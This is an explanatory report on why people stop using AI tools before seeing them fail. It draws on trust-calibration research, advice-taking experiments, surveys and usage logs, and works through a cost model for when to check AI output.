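# Why people stop using AI tools before seeing them fail, and what this means for calibrated trust

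## Trust, reliance and calibration

Preemptive abandonment means giving up an available AI tool, for every task or for one kind of task, without having seen it fail at them. For example, an accountant might try a chatbot for a week, notice nothing wrong in its answers, and go back to doing the work by hand. Since at least the 1980s, engineers and psychologists have studied why people who work with machines, such as pilots and plant operators, rely on them too much or too little. Preemptive abandonment falls within this field, and researchers who study AI tools still use its vocabulary.

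That vocabulary separates trust from reliance. Trust is a belief or attitude about how well a tool will perform. Reliance is what a person does with the tool's output, such as accepting, checking or ignoring it. Lee and See reviewed earlier definitions in *Trust in automation* (Human Factors, 2004) and found that some writers treated trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to take a risk, and others as the state of being exposed to one. They defined trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help with one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be let down. They treated reliance as a behaviour, which trust does not always produce. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

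People also rely on sources they do not trust and avoid ones they do. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for at least an hour each while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. One student thought AI was terrible at maths but used it anyway, because at two in the morning it was the only help available. Another trusted the teaching assistants' knowledge of the subject but avoided them so as not to be a bother. Eight volunteers are too few to show how common this is, and they described their own habits, which nobody observed. But the situation is an ordinary one, so researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire about trust who has stopped using a tool, or from usage records what people think of it.

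Task difficulty can also change how much people rely on an AI system without changing how much they trust it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk warnings on chatbots' health answers, cites experiments in which complexity and uncertainty had this effect.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator stops monitoring it or lets it bias a decision. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without considering the people who have to work with the result.

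Lee and See give examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. AI researchers now mostly use the terms over-reliance, for accepting outputs that one should have rejected, and under-reliance, for rejecting or avoiding outputs that would have helped.

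Disuse in its classic form tends to follow something the operators have seen. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and even a good alarm produces many of them when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one flight out of 1,000, and an alarm catches nearly every fault but also goes off by mistake in 1% of normal flights. Over 1,000 flights, the crew will hear about ten false alarms for each real one. A crew that starts ignoring the alarm is making a mistake, perhaps a fatal one, but is acting on plenty of experience. Preemptive abandonment is odd because people do it without that experience.

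The 1997 terms describe behaviour. Lee and See's 2004 review tied that behaviour to how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do, and later work on calibrated trust builds on their review. They credit the term "calibration" to papers by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994. Lee and See's graph plots the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

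This definition does not favour high trust. A person who thinks poorly of a poor tool is well calibrated, and low trust that matches low or uncertain reliability and stays open to revision is called calibrated distrust. Lee and See use "distrust" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean only trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities.

They add two concepts that matter a great deal for chatbots, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely a person's trust varies with the system's performance. Someone who trusts an AI translator equally with restaurant menus and legal contracts has poor resolution if it handles menus far better. Specificity is how far trust is tied to particular functions and moments rather than to the whole system over the long run. Without good resolution and specificity, a person can have the right average level of trust and still accept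 wrong answers.

Researchers can measure calibration by comparing people's judgments of a tool with its performance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 skin lesions each, with an AI's estimate of how likely each lesion was to be melanoma. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, and the researchers measured the distance between those ratings and the AI's performance on the cases that participant had seen. Participants had trouble distinguishing their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. Researchers distinguish these concepts more clearly than most people do, so a survey answer about "trust" may mean either.

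### The advice-taking experiment

Much of the evidence on reliance comes from one kind of experiment, the judge-advisor system. Psychologists developed it to study how people take advice from one another, and according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020. The participant, as judge, answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a sequential procedure. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so the results are more informative about the general public than about professionals.

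In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. For each decision, they picked one of four or five options and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw a message from the AI and the same question with their first choice already filled in, which they could keep or change. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. The AI gave 213 of them advice every time and occasionally withheld it from the rest.

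Advice acceptance, the main measure, equals 1 if the participant changes her first answer to the option the AI recommended and 0 if she does not. Wolczynski and colleagues measured it on the last two decisions. To ensure that the advice always differed from the first answer, they gave each question two good options and several clearly worse ones. If a participant had already chosen a good option, the AI recommended the other good one.

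Among the 213 people who received advice every time, those who rated their own financial skill in the top 30% accepted it in 38.2% of cases, and the rest in 73.4%. The advice was sound throughout, so nobody in either group was reacting to a bad recommendation. Acceptance rates don't measure how often people chose badly, because participants who already held one of the good options lost nothing by keeping it.

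Many experiments don't offer two good options, so the AI often recommends what the participant has already chosen. These cases don't measure reliance, because the participant would have given the same answer alone. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore separates two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Suppose someone answers 20 questions, agrees with the AI from the start on 12 and switches to its answer on 3 of the other 8. Her agreement fraction is 15/20, or 75%, which looks like heavy dependence on the AI. But her switch fraction is 3/8, or 37.5%, so she rejected the advice most of the times it could have changed her answer.

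When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and ends at 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

To judge whether the switching was wise, one also has to know who was right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) sorts the cases of initial disagreement accordingly. Here are the 8 disagreements from the example above, with invented numbers for who was right:

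| | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first answer wrong | 2 (good reliance) | 3 (under-reliance) |
| AI wrong, first answer right | 1 (over-reliance) | 2 (good self-reliance) |

She followed good advice 2 times out of 5 and resisted bad advice 2 times out of 3. A person can do well on one of these rates and badly on the other. For example, someone who ignores the AI altogether scores perfectly on resisting bad advice and zero on following good advice. Low rates of following good advice are also how laboratory studies detect algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgment even when an algorithm's is at least as accurate.

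The design is limited for studying people who stop using AI tools, because participants keep receiving the AI's advice unless they quit the study. They can only reject its answers one at a time, whereas at home or at work they could stop using the tool altogether. Low acceptance in an experiment is therefore at most a hint that someone would have stopped using the tool.

### Reliability depends on the task and the version

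A tool's reliability varies from case to case, so calibrated trust has to vary too. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a model to predict whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year. It was right for 80% of the people in the test data. They grouped people by where the model tended to go wrong, and its accuracy was above 80% in some groups and below 80% in others. A user who was 80% confident in every prediction would have had the right level of confidence on average, but would have trusted the model too much on some people and too little on others.

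The range is much wider for a chatbot, which will attempt nearly anything. GPT-6 Luna was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in the autumn of 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) gives its results on HealthBench, a set of health questions that OpenAI uses for testing. After an update on 29 October, Luna scored 93.3 out of 100 on one variant, HealthBench Consensus, and 22.8 on another, HealthBench Hard. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, and the variants are not strictly comparable. But a person wondering whether ChatGPT is good at health questions would get a different impression depending on which sort of question she tried first.

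The model behind ChatGPT also changes while the name on the screen stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced a new default model for free users on 6 August. GPT-6 Luna replaced it on 7 October, and an update followed on 29 October, making three models in twelve weeks. The update made answers about 12% shorter and less flattering, but in OpenAI's tests it made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. Infobae notes that OpenAI showed these error rates only in a chart, without giving figures in the text, so it is hard to say how much a user would notice. Someone who formed an opinion of ChatGPT in mid-October would have trusted it slightly too much by November, while someone who tried it in August and never came back would have been judging it slightly too harshly.

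An upgrade that improves a model's average performance can still make it worse at a particular task. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive models at judging how relevant documents are to a search query. With one set of instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than its 3.1 predecessor but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older model had judged correctly. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested the trustworthiness of four families of openly available chat models and found that scores fell in 47.5% of the steps from one generation to the next. That figure is exploratory and covers only four families, but it suggests that an opinion of one version, good or bad, may not hold for the next.

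This makes it hard to judge whether someone who stops using a tool early has well-calibrated trust. If the tool would have served her well on her own tasks, her trust is below Lee and See's diagonal and her leaving is disuse. If it would have let her down, her trust may be on the diagonal. In either case, an observer sees only a person who stopped without having seen a failure. Encouraging more caution is not an obvious remedy, since *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites evidence that lowering people's trust may lead them to avoid a system entirely without making their decisions about it any better calibrated. How, then, could people who leave before seeing a failure find out whether they were right to?

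## What counts as leaving before a failure

To find out whether people were right to leave a tool early, researchers first have to pick them out from everyone else who isn't using it. Someone has preemptively abandoned a tool if three things are true:

1. The tool was available to her, and she had tried or adopted it for the task in question.
2. She then stopped using it for that task, or used it much less.
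3. She had not seen it fail at that task.

People who never tried the tool don't meet the first condition. They are non-adopters, and their opinions of the tool don't come from using it. People who lose access don't count as abandoning it either. In early 2026, many Microsoft engineers could use Claude Code or Copilot CLI, two agents that write and change code on instructions typed at a command line. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed their use until 29 April. Shortly afterwards, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Copilot CLI. The researchers left out the weeks after that because the policy would have reduced Claude Code use.

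Discontinuance means stopping after a period of use, for any reason. Preemptive abandonment is one form of it, but most theories of discontinuance are about disappointment. Du and He (2026), in *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English*, describe the usual account, in which people compare a tool with what they expected and leave if it falls short. They surveyed 746 Chinese university students who had used AI tools to learn English outside class. Students who were more dissatisfied or frustrated were more inclined to stop, and frustration was the stronger predictor. But the two measures overlap, because both include the same statement about feeling frustrated. The survey also measured only students' intention to stop, at a single moment, not whether they did.

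Their survey asked students to rate their concern that AI tools might give inaccurate help, harm their learning or expose their data, and a student can have these worries without ever having seen a tool make a mistake. The worries had the highest average score of anything in the survey, 3.32 out of 5, and students who worried more also tended to be more dissatisfied and frustrated. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026) lists conflict with established teaching practices among the reasons teachers might stop, and that doesn't require a failure either. Studies of discontinuance therefore probably include some people who left before seeing a failure, but they don't separate them from people who left because the tool disappointed them.

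A person may also stop because the answer she got was good enough. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a parking fine, understands the explanation and closes the window has finished her task without abandoning the chatbot. For this report's purposes, she has stopped using it only if, the next time she has a similar task, the chatbot is still available and she does the task some other way.

Her reason for leaving may be sensible. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) collected 210 written explanations from scientists who write code but had not tried AI tools or did not use them regularly. Some of those who saw no need for the tools thought their programming was too simple to require them, while others already had resources such as the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. A scientist who tried an AI tool, found no fault with it and went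 back to Stack Overflow meets all three conditions. The term "preemptive abandonment" describes what she did and doesn't imply that she was wrong.

### Hard cases

Suppose a lawyer has used a chatbot for legal research for a month without trouble. She reads that another lawyer filed a document citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and she stops. She meets all three conditions, because the failure was in someone else's filing. The story is evidence about the very task she was using the tool for, but she may not know which tool the other lawyer used, what he asked it, or how many lawyers got sound citations that week. Whether this evidence justifies stopping is a separate question from whether she had seen a failure.

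She can be compared with Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Louisiana whom O'Brien and Sanders (2026) interviewed for the Associated Press in *‘I don’t need help’*. Bloch tried AI for legal research and found that even tools custom-built for legal work made things up. If she has given up on it for research, she did so after seeing it fail. But she uses ChatGPT to help her write letters and emails diplomatically. The same person can be disappointed with AI for one task and content with it for another, so researchers have to ask about each task separately.

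Another of their interviewees, Thuy Pisone, is a contract administrator in Maryland who uses AI every week for mundane tasks. Colleagues told her it could make her PowerPoint slides, but she prefers to make them herself because she took time to learn how. She seems never to have tried AI for slides, which makes her a non-adopter for that task.

A user who saw an old version make a mistake is harder to classify. Suppose ChatGPT gave her a wrong answer about her taxes in August, and she left the same day. She left after a failure, and the release of a new model in October doesn't change that. Now suppose she came back in October, got good answers for a few weeks, and then stopped because she still remembered the August mistake. She left the October model without seeing it fail. To classify her, a researcher would need to know which version she was using as well as which product.

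Some users could not have recognised an error. Someone who uses AI to translate letters into Polish, which she can't read, will see no failure however bad the translations are. If she stops, she still meets the third condition, which is about what she had to go on when she decided. But the fact that she saw no errors is almost no evidence about the tool's quality, whereas it is good evidence when an accountant has checked every figure and found none wrong. Researchers should therefore record whether users could have spotted a mistake. Other users take a correct answer for a wrong one and leave. By the same reasoning, they belong with the disappointed, since they left over what looked to them like a failure.

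Finally, an employee may keep the tool open and ignore it. In a field experiment on Alibaba's customer service, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that staff with an AI assistant used it in about 21.5% of chats on average. An employee who took its suggestions for a month and has ignored them since has abandoned it, even if it stays open on her screen, while one who ignored it from the start never adopted it. Counting everyone who has the assistant open would include both as users.

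The same problem arises in *Exploring AI Non-Adoption in Human-AI Teams* (Nissing, Siemon and Blomqvist, 2026), a study of 45 people who worked in small teams for ten weeks. Some of the teams had AI bots and hardly used them, partly because members did not find them useful. The researchers call this non-adoption, which is the right name for anyone who never tried the bot but not for anyone who tried it in the first week and then stopped using it.

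### What surveys of non-users count

Surveys of people who don't use AI mostly count people who never began. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) covered 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, and 51% said they did not use AI chatbots. Pew then asked these 2,502 people how far each of five things was a reason:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
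|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

People rated each reason separately, so one person could name several major ones. The reasons did not include having tried a chatbot and been dissatisfied with it. A person who distrusts chatbots' accuracy may have received a bad answer from one or only read about bad answers, and the 45% includes both groups.

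The wording of the main question also matters. In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, but in 2026 it asked "Do you ever use" one. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and then gave it up would answer yes to the 2024 question, like people who still use it, and no to the 2026 question, like people who never started. Asking each person both questions would identify those who had stopped.

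*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calls the whole group "non-adopters". That is probably right for most of them, given that 55% cited not knowing how to use chatbots as at least a minor reason for not using them. Of the group, 67% said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and only 5% said they were very or extremely likely to.

Pew also asked chatbot users what they use chatbots for. It found that 86% search for information, 42% get medical advice and 27% get news. The 58% who don't get medical advice could include people who tried it once and stopped, but the survey can't distinguish them from people who never considered it.

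Gallup, the polling company, surveyed people closer to the definition, because their employers had already given them AI tools. Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, reports on its February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees. These are the reasons given by workers at organisations that make AI available:

| Reason | Don't use AI | Use it infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep doing their work the way they do it now | 46% | 36% |
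| Concerned about data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can assist with their work | 39% | 22% |

The most common answer is a preference for the current way of working. Someone who left before seeing the tool fail might well choose it, but so might someone who has never opened the tool. The two columns differ most on ethics and usefulness, but infrequent users may have cut back or may never have used the tool much, and these figures don't show which.

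In Gallup's survey, about a quarter of the non-users with tools available said they had used AI at work and didn't find it helpful, according to O'Brien and Sanders. This group includes all or most of the people who were disappointed, but "not helpful" could mean that the answers were wrong or only that they saved no time. The other three-quarters must be mostly people who never started, plus an unknown number who started, had no complaint and stopped.

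*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) divided 373 Italian non-users into 151 (40.5%) who did not know about chatbots or could not use them, and 222 (59.5%) who preferred not to use them or saw no use for them. The second group could include former users, but the paper grouped people by their reasons for non-use, not by past use. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 UK adults deliberately limit how much AI they use. The most common reasons were data privacy and security (29%) and a preference for their current way of working (22%). Limiting is a choice about how much to use, so it comes closer to the second condition than non-use does. But a person who decided from the start to use AI only for recipes is limiting her use without having reduced it.

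### Reported falls in heavy use

Some news reports seem to show people giving up AI in large numbers. The headline of TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* says that heavy daily use "has plummeted 31%" in a year. The figure comes from a survey of 1,008 people by TechRadar's owner, Future. It is a relative drop, so the share using chatbots several times a day fell from about 20% to 14%. That is still a notable fall, and the share who don't use chatbots at all rose to 30%.

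The article compares one year's results with the last but doesn't mention following the same people. Future's readers use generative AI daily at about twice the rate of other respondents. If the second survey included fewer of them, heavy use would have fallen even if nobody had changed their habits.

The claim that 43% of people have stopped using ChatGPT has a weaker basis. It comes from Malwarebytes' *90% of people don't trust AI with their data* (2026), a survey of 1,235 readers of the security company's newsletter. Malwarebytes acknowledges that this sample is probably skewed towards people who care about privacy. The survey is unusual in asking about stopping, and people who stop over privacy may well have seen no errors, but it can't show how common such people are among the public.

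Better samples show AI use growing. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, and 32% used it a few times a week or more. In February, according to O'Brien and Sanders, the shares were roughly five in ten and three in ten. But AI use can grow even while many people leave. If 10 of every 100 employees give up AI over a year while 15 others take it up, the total rises by five and doesn't show that ten left.

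### People who began and then stopped

Finding the ten requires records of the same people over time, or at least questions about their past. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of 5,512 people aged 20 to 64, gives a rough upper limit on how many people had stopped. It found that 63.5% had used generative AI at some point and 37.4% had used it in the previous week, so at most about 26% had given it up. The true figure must be well below that, because the 26% includes people who use AI only once or twice a month.

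Usage logs are better evidence because they don't depend on memory. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. One in ten of those given access never used it. The share using it in a given week peaked at 55% when they first got access and settled at around 37% in the last two months. The researchers attribute the early peak to novelty and to training sessions at some firms.

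The drop from 55% to 37% may not mean that a sizeable group tried Copilot and left. The weekly figure could reflect the same people each week or different people using it on and off, and only 1.6% used it every week. The logs also didn't record the content of anyone's work, so they can't show whether those who left had seen an error. A worker's firm predicted her use better than her own previous work habits did. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. All the firms had the same product, so the quality of its answers is unlikely to explain much of that range. The workers were also using an early version, so these findings may not apply to the assistants of late 2026.

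Microsoft's study of its own engineers comes closest to the definition. Murphy-Hill and colleagues knew which engineers could use Copilot CLI, so they could tell people who left it from people who never had it. To separate those who "tried and stayed" from those who "tried and abandoned", they counted an engineer as having stayed if she used it on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with her first use. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, and this one counts an engineer who used the tool on four days and then went on holiday as having abandoned it.

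Their results suggest that leaving often depends on what other tools people have. Engineers who had already used Copilot inside their code editor had 49% to 83% higher odds of trying the command-line version than engineers who hadn't, but 12% to 15% lower odds of staying with it, perhaps because the editor version was good enough for them. The engineers who had been submitting the most code were more likely to stay, perhaps because they had more occasions to use the tool. Engineers whose colleagues used it were also more likely to stay. All of these patterns could occur without anyone seeing a failure, but the logs don't record why people stopped. The researchers also surveyed people who had attended an internal event about these tools, and got 609 responses. The survey asked how the tools had changed respondents' work, a question that doesn't suit people who had stopped using them.

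Logs from a single model can make leaving AI tools look far more common than it is. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) tracked people who started using particular AI models and found that only about 5% were still active on the same model in the twelfth week. Even among experienced users, fewer than half used the model again at any point in those twelve weeks. But somebody who moves to another model counts as having left the first, so these figures are mostly evidence about switching.

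Averages over all users can also mislead. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found strong trends in chatbot conversations over time across the whole population of users, while individual users changed much less. In the data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, this was because people who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. Average use could likewise fall because newcomers are less keen, even if nobody cuts back. The study also excluded users who were active on fewer than four days, which made sense for studying how people change but removed the people who leave earliest.

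Seeing a failure doesn't always drive people away, either. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) estimated hazard ratios for when undergraduates stopped using ChatGPT. A ratio below 1 means that people who had a particular experience were less likely to leave at any given point than people who hadn't. The ratio for unintended or inconsistent answers was 0.01, and one student continued through 141 turns of errors while trying to get a line of code to work. The ratio is too extreme to take at face value. Students who stay longer have more chances to run into errors, so errors and long use would be correlated even if errors didn't affect whether people stayed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that anyone who left had seen a mistake.

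Surveys that return to the same people could show why some stop using AI tools, but they tend to be small. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), 27 developers at an Italian software company answered a survey in August 2024, and 17 answered a second six months later. The researchers think the other ten were probably just tired of surveys. They may be right, but developers who had given up on AI tools would also have less reason to answer questions about them, and if all ten had given up, the result would be very different.

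To measure preemptive abandonment, researchers would need a list of who has the tool, logs of what they use it for, and a short questionnaire sent soon after someone stops using it for a task. They would ask whether the person had seen the tool make a mistake at that task, whether they could have recognized one, and what they use now instead. Researchers could then check a sample of the tool's answers to that person for errors they had missed. Microsoft already had the list and the logs, so a company in its position could do this cheaply, as long as enough of the people who had stopped were willing to reply.

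## How calibrated distrust differs from leaving too early

A company that sent out such a questionnaire would learn who had stopped using a tool and what they had seen it do. It still wouldn't know whether they had trusted the tool too little, because people who distrust a tool may keep using it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% were using AI tools or planning to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% distrusted the tools but were using them or planning to.

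Libnanews' *Developers* reports that almost half of the developers in the 2026 survey trust AI when they can easily check its work, and that 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. Only 17.2% use no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, so most of those who wouldn't trust AI with an important decision must still use it for something. The respondents were volunteers Stack Overflow recruited largely through its own site and mailing list, so they may not be typical of developers.

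The general public shows a similar pattern. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of these adults, 63% used generative AI at least occasionally but only 11% considered its results very trustworthy, so at least half used it without great confidence in it. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked results at least sometimes.

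### Three ways to do one task

Suppose a paralegal has to summarise a contract and never makes errors in her own summaries. She can write the summary herself, use an AI tool's summary without checking it, or check the AI's summary before using it. Let p be the chance that the AI's summary is right, and let the downsides of each option be measured in minutes. The numbers that follow are invented.

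Working alone costs 60.

Accepting the AI's summary unchecked costs 5 minutes to obtain it. If it contains an error, she doesn't notice, and the consequences cost her 300 minutes later on. The average cost is

5 + 300(1 − p)

Checking the summary takes another 15 minutes and catches 90% of errors. When she catches one, she redoes the work by hand in 60 minutes. When she misses one, it still costs her 300. A wrong summary therefore adds 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 84 minutes on average, and checked use costs

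20 + 84(1 − p)

| Chance that the AI is right | Alone | Unchecked | Checked | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 185 | 70 | Alone |
| 60% | 60 | 125 | 54 | Checked |
| 70% | 60 | 95 | 45 | Checked |
| 90% | 60 | 35 | 28 | Checked |
| 97% | 60 | 14 | 23 | Unchecked |

The best choice changes where two options cost the same. Checked use costs the same as working alone when 20 + 84(1 − p) = 60, which gives 1 − p = 40/84 and p ≈ 0.52. Checked and unchecked use cost the same when 20 + 84(1 − p) = 5 + 300(1 − p), which gives 1 − p = 15/216 and p ≈ 0.93. She should do the work herself if p is below 0.52, check the AI's summary if p is between 0.52 and 0.93, and accept it unchecked if p is above 0.93.

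She has good reason to distrust a tool that is right 70% of the time, but also to keep using it. Accepting its summaries unchecked would take up 95 minutes of her time on average, far more than writing them herself. If she checks them, the job takes about 45 minutes, a quarter less than working alone.

Now suppose the paralegal forgets that she could check the summary, and compares only working alone with accepting it. These options are equally good when 5 + 300(1 − p) = 60, at p ≈ 0.82. She would give up on any tool that was right less than 82% of the time, including the one that is right 70% of the time. Her opinion of the tool could be perfectly accurate, and she would still lose 15 minutes on every contract. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents may have reasoned this way: "My job relies on fact, therefore I have little use for AI." That follows if the person can't check facts quickly.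 If they can, the reasoning leaves out the option of using AI and checking its output.

But if the paralegal knows she won't check, perhaps because she is always in a hurry, she is right to leave. Her choice really is between 60 minutes and 95.

### How the thresholds move

The thresholds depend on the task as well as the tool. If a missed error loses her 600 minutes instead of 300, she should check when the tool's accuracy is between about 65% and 97%. A tool that is right 60% of the time is therefore worth using, with checks, for an ordinary contract but not for a risky one. If an error loses her only the 60 minutes she needs to redo the summary, checking is never worthwhile, because it adds 15 minutes and saves nothing. The range also narrows from both ends as checking takes longer.

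The assumption that her own work is perfect makes leaving look better than it usually is. If one in ten of her own summaries contained an error that wasted 300 minutes, working alone would take an average of 90 minutes per summary, including the time lost to errors. Using the tool and checking its output would then take less time on average, as long as the tool was right more than about 37% of the time.

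She doesn't need to know p exactly. If the tool is right 70% of the time and she thinks it is right 60% of the time, she will still check its work, so her mistake does no harm. If she thinks it is right only 50% of the time, she will leave. Trust can therefore be below Lee and See's diagonal without harm, as long as it stays on the correct side of the threshold.

In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) derives similar thresholds for readers who can ignore, verify or trust a research paper. Let V be the value of using a correct paper, D the damage from using a wrong one, c the cost of verifying, and ρ (rho) the chance that the paper is correct, which readers judge by the author's reputation. Readers should verify a paper rather than ignore it when the expected gain, ρV, is at least c, and verify it rather than trust it when the expected damage avoided, (1 − ρ)D, is at least c. With V = 1,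 D = 2 and c = 0.2, they should ignore papers with less than a 20% chance of being correct, trust those with more than a 90% chance, and verify the rest. Verification catches every error in this model, so D affects only the upper threshold. The paralegal misses some errors, so the cost of an error affects both of her thresholds.

People also differ in how well they check an AI's work. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. In their basic model, a worker does best by delegating either every task or none, so a small difference in checking skill can determine whether someone uses the AI or works by hand. Someone who stops using a tool may therefore trust it as much as someone who keeps using it.

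Huang and colleagues also consider workers who think an AI is right 60% of the time when it is right 65% of the time. This underestimate leads more of them to work by hand. Some miss out on real gains, but others would have delegated the work without checking it properly, so their employer is better off when they do it by hand. Underestimating a tool can thus protect people who are bad at checking. The result is purely mathematical and assumes workers weigh trade-offs correctly, which real workers may not.

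### Is early leaving a failure of calibration?

There is a simple argument that people who leave early must have miscalibrated trust:

1. To have calibrated trust in a tool, a person needs evidence of how reliable it is at the task.
2. That evidence comes from her own use of the tool.
3. A person who leaves before seeing a failure has no such evidence.
4. So her trust is not calibrated.

All three premises are too strong as they stand.

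Trust can match a tool's reliability by luck. Suppose a man who has barely tried a translation tool guesses that it gets half his sentences right, and it does. His trust is calibrated, although he has almost no evidence. But he has no reason to change his mind when a better version replaces the one he tried. Distrust has to stay open to revision to remain calibrated over time, so a lucky guess isn't enough.

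Evidence also doesn't have to come from one's own use of a tool. It can come from published error rates or colleagues' experiences. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person who distrusts one thing has to trust something else, such as her own experience of the subject, her training or reports in the media. In one of its examples, a computer scientist with no medical knowledge distrusts an AI's diagnosis because she notices artefacts in the image. She has good grounds for distrust even if she has never used that AI before.

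But second-hand evidence is often too vague for deciding whether to leave. The paralegal needs to know whether the tool is right more than 52% of the time on contracts like hers, and she can't learn that from a news story about another lawyer's invented citations. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents asked for this kind of information, such as the percentage of answers that are wrong and the kinds of question on which AI is more reliable.

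People's estimates may also depend more on their general attitude to AI than on what they know about its errors. Kelley and colleagues found no significant difference between users and non-users in their odds of saying that generative AI often makes mistakes. But people who were very or extremely concerned about AI had 4.55 times the odds of saying so of people who were not concerned. The survey can't show whether concern makes people expect mistakes or expecting mistakes makes them concerned. Still, if people learned about errors mainly by using the tools, users and non-users should have differed more.

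Even experts don't rely much on published scores. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes interviews with eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, which rank AI models by their test results. Their scepticism about models came more from colleagues and personal experience than from the rankings. The sample was small, but the researchers were unusually well equipped to interpret test scores.

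Using a tool isn't always enough to produce good evidence either, because the user also has to check its output. Ventura and colleagues showed people an AI's predictions about skin lesions and expected their trust to become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but found no sign of this. A likely explanation is that the participants, unlike the researchers, didn't know which lesions were melanomas, so they couldn't check the predictions, like the user who couldn't read her Polish letters.

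People who leave an AI tool early often do have evidence about it, which makes their decision harder to justify. Suppose the paralegal checked ten of the AI's summaries thoroughly and all ten were right. If the tool were right only 52% of the time, that would happen about once in 700 attempts. If she left because she thought it was unreliable, she went against what she had seen. With only two correct summaries, she would have learned much less, since a tool that was right 52% of the time would produce two in a row 27% of the time. People who tried a tool only once or twice, or who couldn't check its output, have little or no evidence.

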